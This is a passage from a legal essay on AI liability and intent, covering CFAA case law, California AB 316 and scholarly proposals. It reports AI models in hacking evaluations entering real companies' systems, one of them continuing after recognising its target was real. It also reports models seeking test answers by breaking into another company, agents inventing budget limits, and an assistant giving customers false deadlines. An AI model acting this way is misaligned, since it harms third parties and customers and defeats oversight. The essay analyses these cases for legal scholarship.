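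The other company was Anthropic, which looked for similar cases after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had asked the models to break into invented companies and told them they had no internet connection. The models did have one, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that supplied the test environment, and neither company knew.

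The models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. One older model recognised that its target was real and carried on. Another suspected its target was real but reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated, and a newer model stopped.

Both companies had told their models to attack something. When Anthropic's models entered real systems, they were mostly trying to do what it had asked, because they mistook those systems for practice targets. Anthropic is like Anscombe's man who saws a plank without knowing that it belongs to Smith. Its act was intentional under the description "attacking the practice target" but not under "attacking a real company", because nobody at Anthropic knew that the second description applied. OpenAI had asked its models to exploit flaws in practice software, and they looked for the answers in another company's systems. That looks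 more like version B before anyone has read the test report, since the company rewarded a result and the models found a forbidden way to get it.

### A worm and the word "intentionally"

The key words in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US anti-hacking law that Amazon invoked against Perplexity, are "intentionally accesses". The leading case on a program that did more than its author expected is the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, released a program in November 1988 that copied itself from computer to computer. He wanted to show how weak network security was.

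Morris didn't want the program to do damage, and he designed it to take up little of each computer's time. Before copying itself, it checked whether the computer already had a copy. He worried that other programmers would defeat it by making their computers falsely report one, so he programmed it to copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often computers would be checked. Copies piled up, and computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres, which each spent between $200 and more than $53,000 on dealing with it. When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend sent out instructions for stopping it, but the network was too clogged to deliver them in time.

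A jury convicted Morris, and he received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine. On appeal, he argued that prosecutors should have had to prove he intended the damage as well as the access. The Second Circuit disagreed. The 1984 version of the law had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage. In 1986 Congress changed the word to "intentionally" and, in the provision Morris had broken, put it only before the access. The senators behind the change wanted to protect people who merely "stumbled into" somebody else's files, a concern that no longer applied once a person had deliberately entered without permission.

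Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, cite *Morris* as a guide to the July incidents because Morris's program also spread and did damage without further direction from him. They suggest that running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some route to the internet could count as recklessness. But *Morris* removes the need to prove intent only for the damage. Morris intended his program to enter computers he had no right to enter, and that intent seems to be missing at OpenAI and Anthropic.

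The current wording doesn't obviously help prosecutors. The text in Open Casebook's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)* includes one offence of transmitting a program and intentionally causing damage, and another of intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and then recklessly causing damage. Cohen and colleagues rely on the second, in which recklessness applies only to the damage. Even if a company was reckless about whether its model would break in, a prosecutor would still have to show that somebody intended the entry.

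Their other example has the same limit. A federal court in Georgia allowed a claim against Porsche over a remote software update that unintentionally damaged a car, but Porsche had meant to reach the car. Under *Morris*, though, a developer that builds a program to enter strangers' computers can't defend itself by saying that the program chose which ones. Morris never picked out the individual computers that his program entered, and that didn't help him, just as it didn't help Briney that he hadn't known who would open the farmhouse door.

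Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) describes three situations. If a user tells an agent to break in, the agent is the user's tool. If the agent does something that nobody could have anticipated, intent is hard to prove unless the company had ignored warnings or switched off safety controls. In the intermediate case, a system with known hacking skills breaks in after receiving vague instructions, and the law firm expects courts to ask whether the break-in was foreseeable enough to meet the law's mental-state requirements.

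That middle test seems too loose for this law. Foreseeability is the usual measure of negligence, and Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" to exclude careless access. But the experiments by Köbis and colleagues show why prosecutors won't want to ignore vague instructions altogether. A better test is whether the person left the instruction vague because they expected the agent to break in and wanted the result. Who accessed the computer is a separate question. On 4 August, five days after the law firm published its advice, the Ninth Circuit decided *Amazon v. Perplexity* and treated the shopping agent as a tool, which meant that its user had accessed the computer.

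English law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to secure unauthorised access, and that OpenAI doesn't appear to have had it. The firm raises the possibility of a new offence of negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can do real damage. Such an offence would describe what went wrong in July much better than a strained reading of "intentionally".

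Mishcon de Reya also expects the next company to have more trouble claiming that it couldn't have foreseen a break-in. That makes a finding of recklessness easier. A finding of intent would require the company to do what the first grocer did, for example by noticing that its models score better when they break into other people's systems and allowing the break-ins for that reason.

### California removes an excuse

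California's AB 316 bars defendants in civil cases who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*. It preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

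The law removes one defence, but it doesn't treat the machine's acts as the developer's intentional acts. The person suing must still prove every element of the claim. The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis that existing law already made people responsible both for their wilful acts and for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. A customer who sues for negligence can therefore win without proving that anyone meant to mislead her, but one who alleges fraud must still prove that intent.

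In version B, the company can no longer say that the assistant invented the false deadline by itself. It can still say that it never intended the false deadline, which a court would have to consider if the claim depended on intent. In version C, the company can say that careful testing would not have revealed the error. Lawyers will probably argue about the line between the barred defence and the permitted one, because "the system did this by itself" and "nobody could have foreseen it" often rest on the same facts. Alston & Bird adds that the law covers only civil liability, so it wouldn't affect a prosecution over the July incidents.

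### What to do when there is no intention to find

Bathaee argues that tests of intent fail for trained systems. Courts usually infer what a programmer wanted from the program's instructions, as they did with Coscia's trading software. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its decisions, we can infer little about its designer's aims from its conduct. Laws that depend on intent, including laws against many of the most serious offences, might then hardly ever apply to what it does.

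This is persuasive about the trading program, but less so about the refund assistant. Spoofing is wrong because of the intention behind an order, so an observer who can't tell why the program withdrew its orders can't tell whether it was spoofing. Giving a false deadline is wrong because of what the customer reads. The managers in version B can know that 8% of the model's answers are false without understanding how it produces them, and their emails may show why they kept it.

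Bathaee proposes a sliding scale. Where an AI system only assists a person who makes the decisions, the ordinary tests of intent should mostly still work. Where it acts on its own, liability should depend on how transparent it is, what limits its makers or users placed on it and how carefully they watched it. He rejects strict liability, because making people pay for harms they can't foresee doesn't teach them which precautions to take. His scale is sensible, but at the autonomous end it measures care, so a court using it there would no longer be looking for intent.

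The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that current AI programs have no intentions and merely create risks on behalf of the people who design, deploy and use them. When an actor's intentions are missing or hard to find, the law can already presume that the actor intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or hold it to an objective standard such as reasonable care. Applied to AI, either approach puts the burden on the companies behind the system.

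Presuming that everyone intends what they could foresee would serve most of the refund customers well, since they want their forty dollars and don't need to know anyone's motives. It would treat Clara and Martin alike, because the consequences of their assistants were equally foreseeable. But where a law reserves its heaviest penalties for people who deceive on purpose, the presumption would put Martin, and perhaps some careless managers, in the same class as Clara. The objective standard avoids this problem because it doesn't use the word "intend".

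In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay argue that courts use legal intent to allocate responsibility, and that it was never a description of someone's state of mind. Contract law, for example, binds people who seem to agree, even if they were privately joking. So a court could treat an AI system's behaviour as intentional for one purpose, such as a negligence or product claim, without doing so for a criminal charge, and the people behind the system would bear the consequences.

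They support this with two experiments. In fifty trials, AI agents faced a series of failures and never drifted from their objective. In a hundred simulated negotiations, agents invented budget limits and costs that their instructions hadn't mentioned. Gervais and Nay think such results make it harder for companies to plead ignorance, so releasing such a system in a sensitive field, or continuing to run it, may be reckless. They don't conclude that the agents had guilty minds. Their argument fits the refund company well because it places the fault in decisions people made with information available to them.

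Gervais and Nay's test for calling a system's behaviour intentional is less convincing. It depends on how independently the system acts, how persistently it pursues a goal, whether its design leads people to rely on it, how opaque it is and where the company uses it. Only reliance has much to do with what the developer wanted. Bathaee also disagrees with them about opacity. He thinks an unexplainable system leaves courts unable to find intent, while Gervais and Nay think courts may draw conclusions against a company that can't explain its system. That may be a good way to encourage companies to keep records. But a model being hard to understand doesn't make anyone's aims clearer, and a company in version C could face a finding of "intentional" behaviour for an error it had tried to prevent.

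Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose using the system itself as evidence about people. A court would treat how the system pursues goals as a stand-in for intent, how it predicts events as a stand-in for foresight, and its safety features as a stand-in for care. It would then draw a diagram of who influenced what, and use it to divide the blame among developers, deployers and users. In one example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent sends out other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material, and everyone involved can say they never asked for the copying.

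The method is most useful for tracing an influence back to a person. If the refund assistant steers customers away from their money, and the training objective rewarded that, then the diagram leads to whoever set the objective. The method is less useful for deciding whether the developer intended the means the system used. In July, the models broke into another company to get high scores. OpenAI had chosen to reward high scores, but not the break-in. A stand-in for intent that counted both would treat every unwanted shortcut as the developer's plan. The system's goals also can't distinguish Clara from Martin, because their assistants are identical. The difference is whether anyone kept the false deadline because it saved money, and the evidence for that is more likely to be in the minutes of the meeting where they read the 8% figure than in the model.
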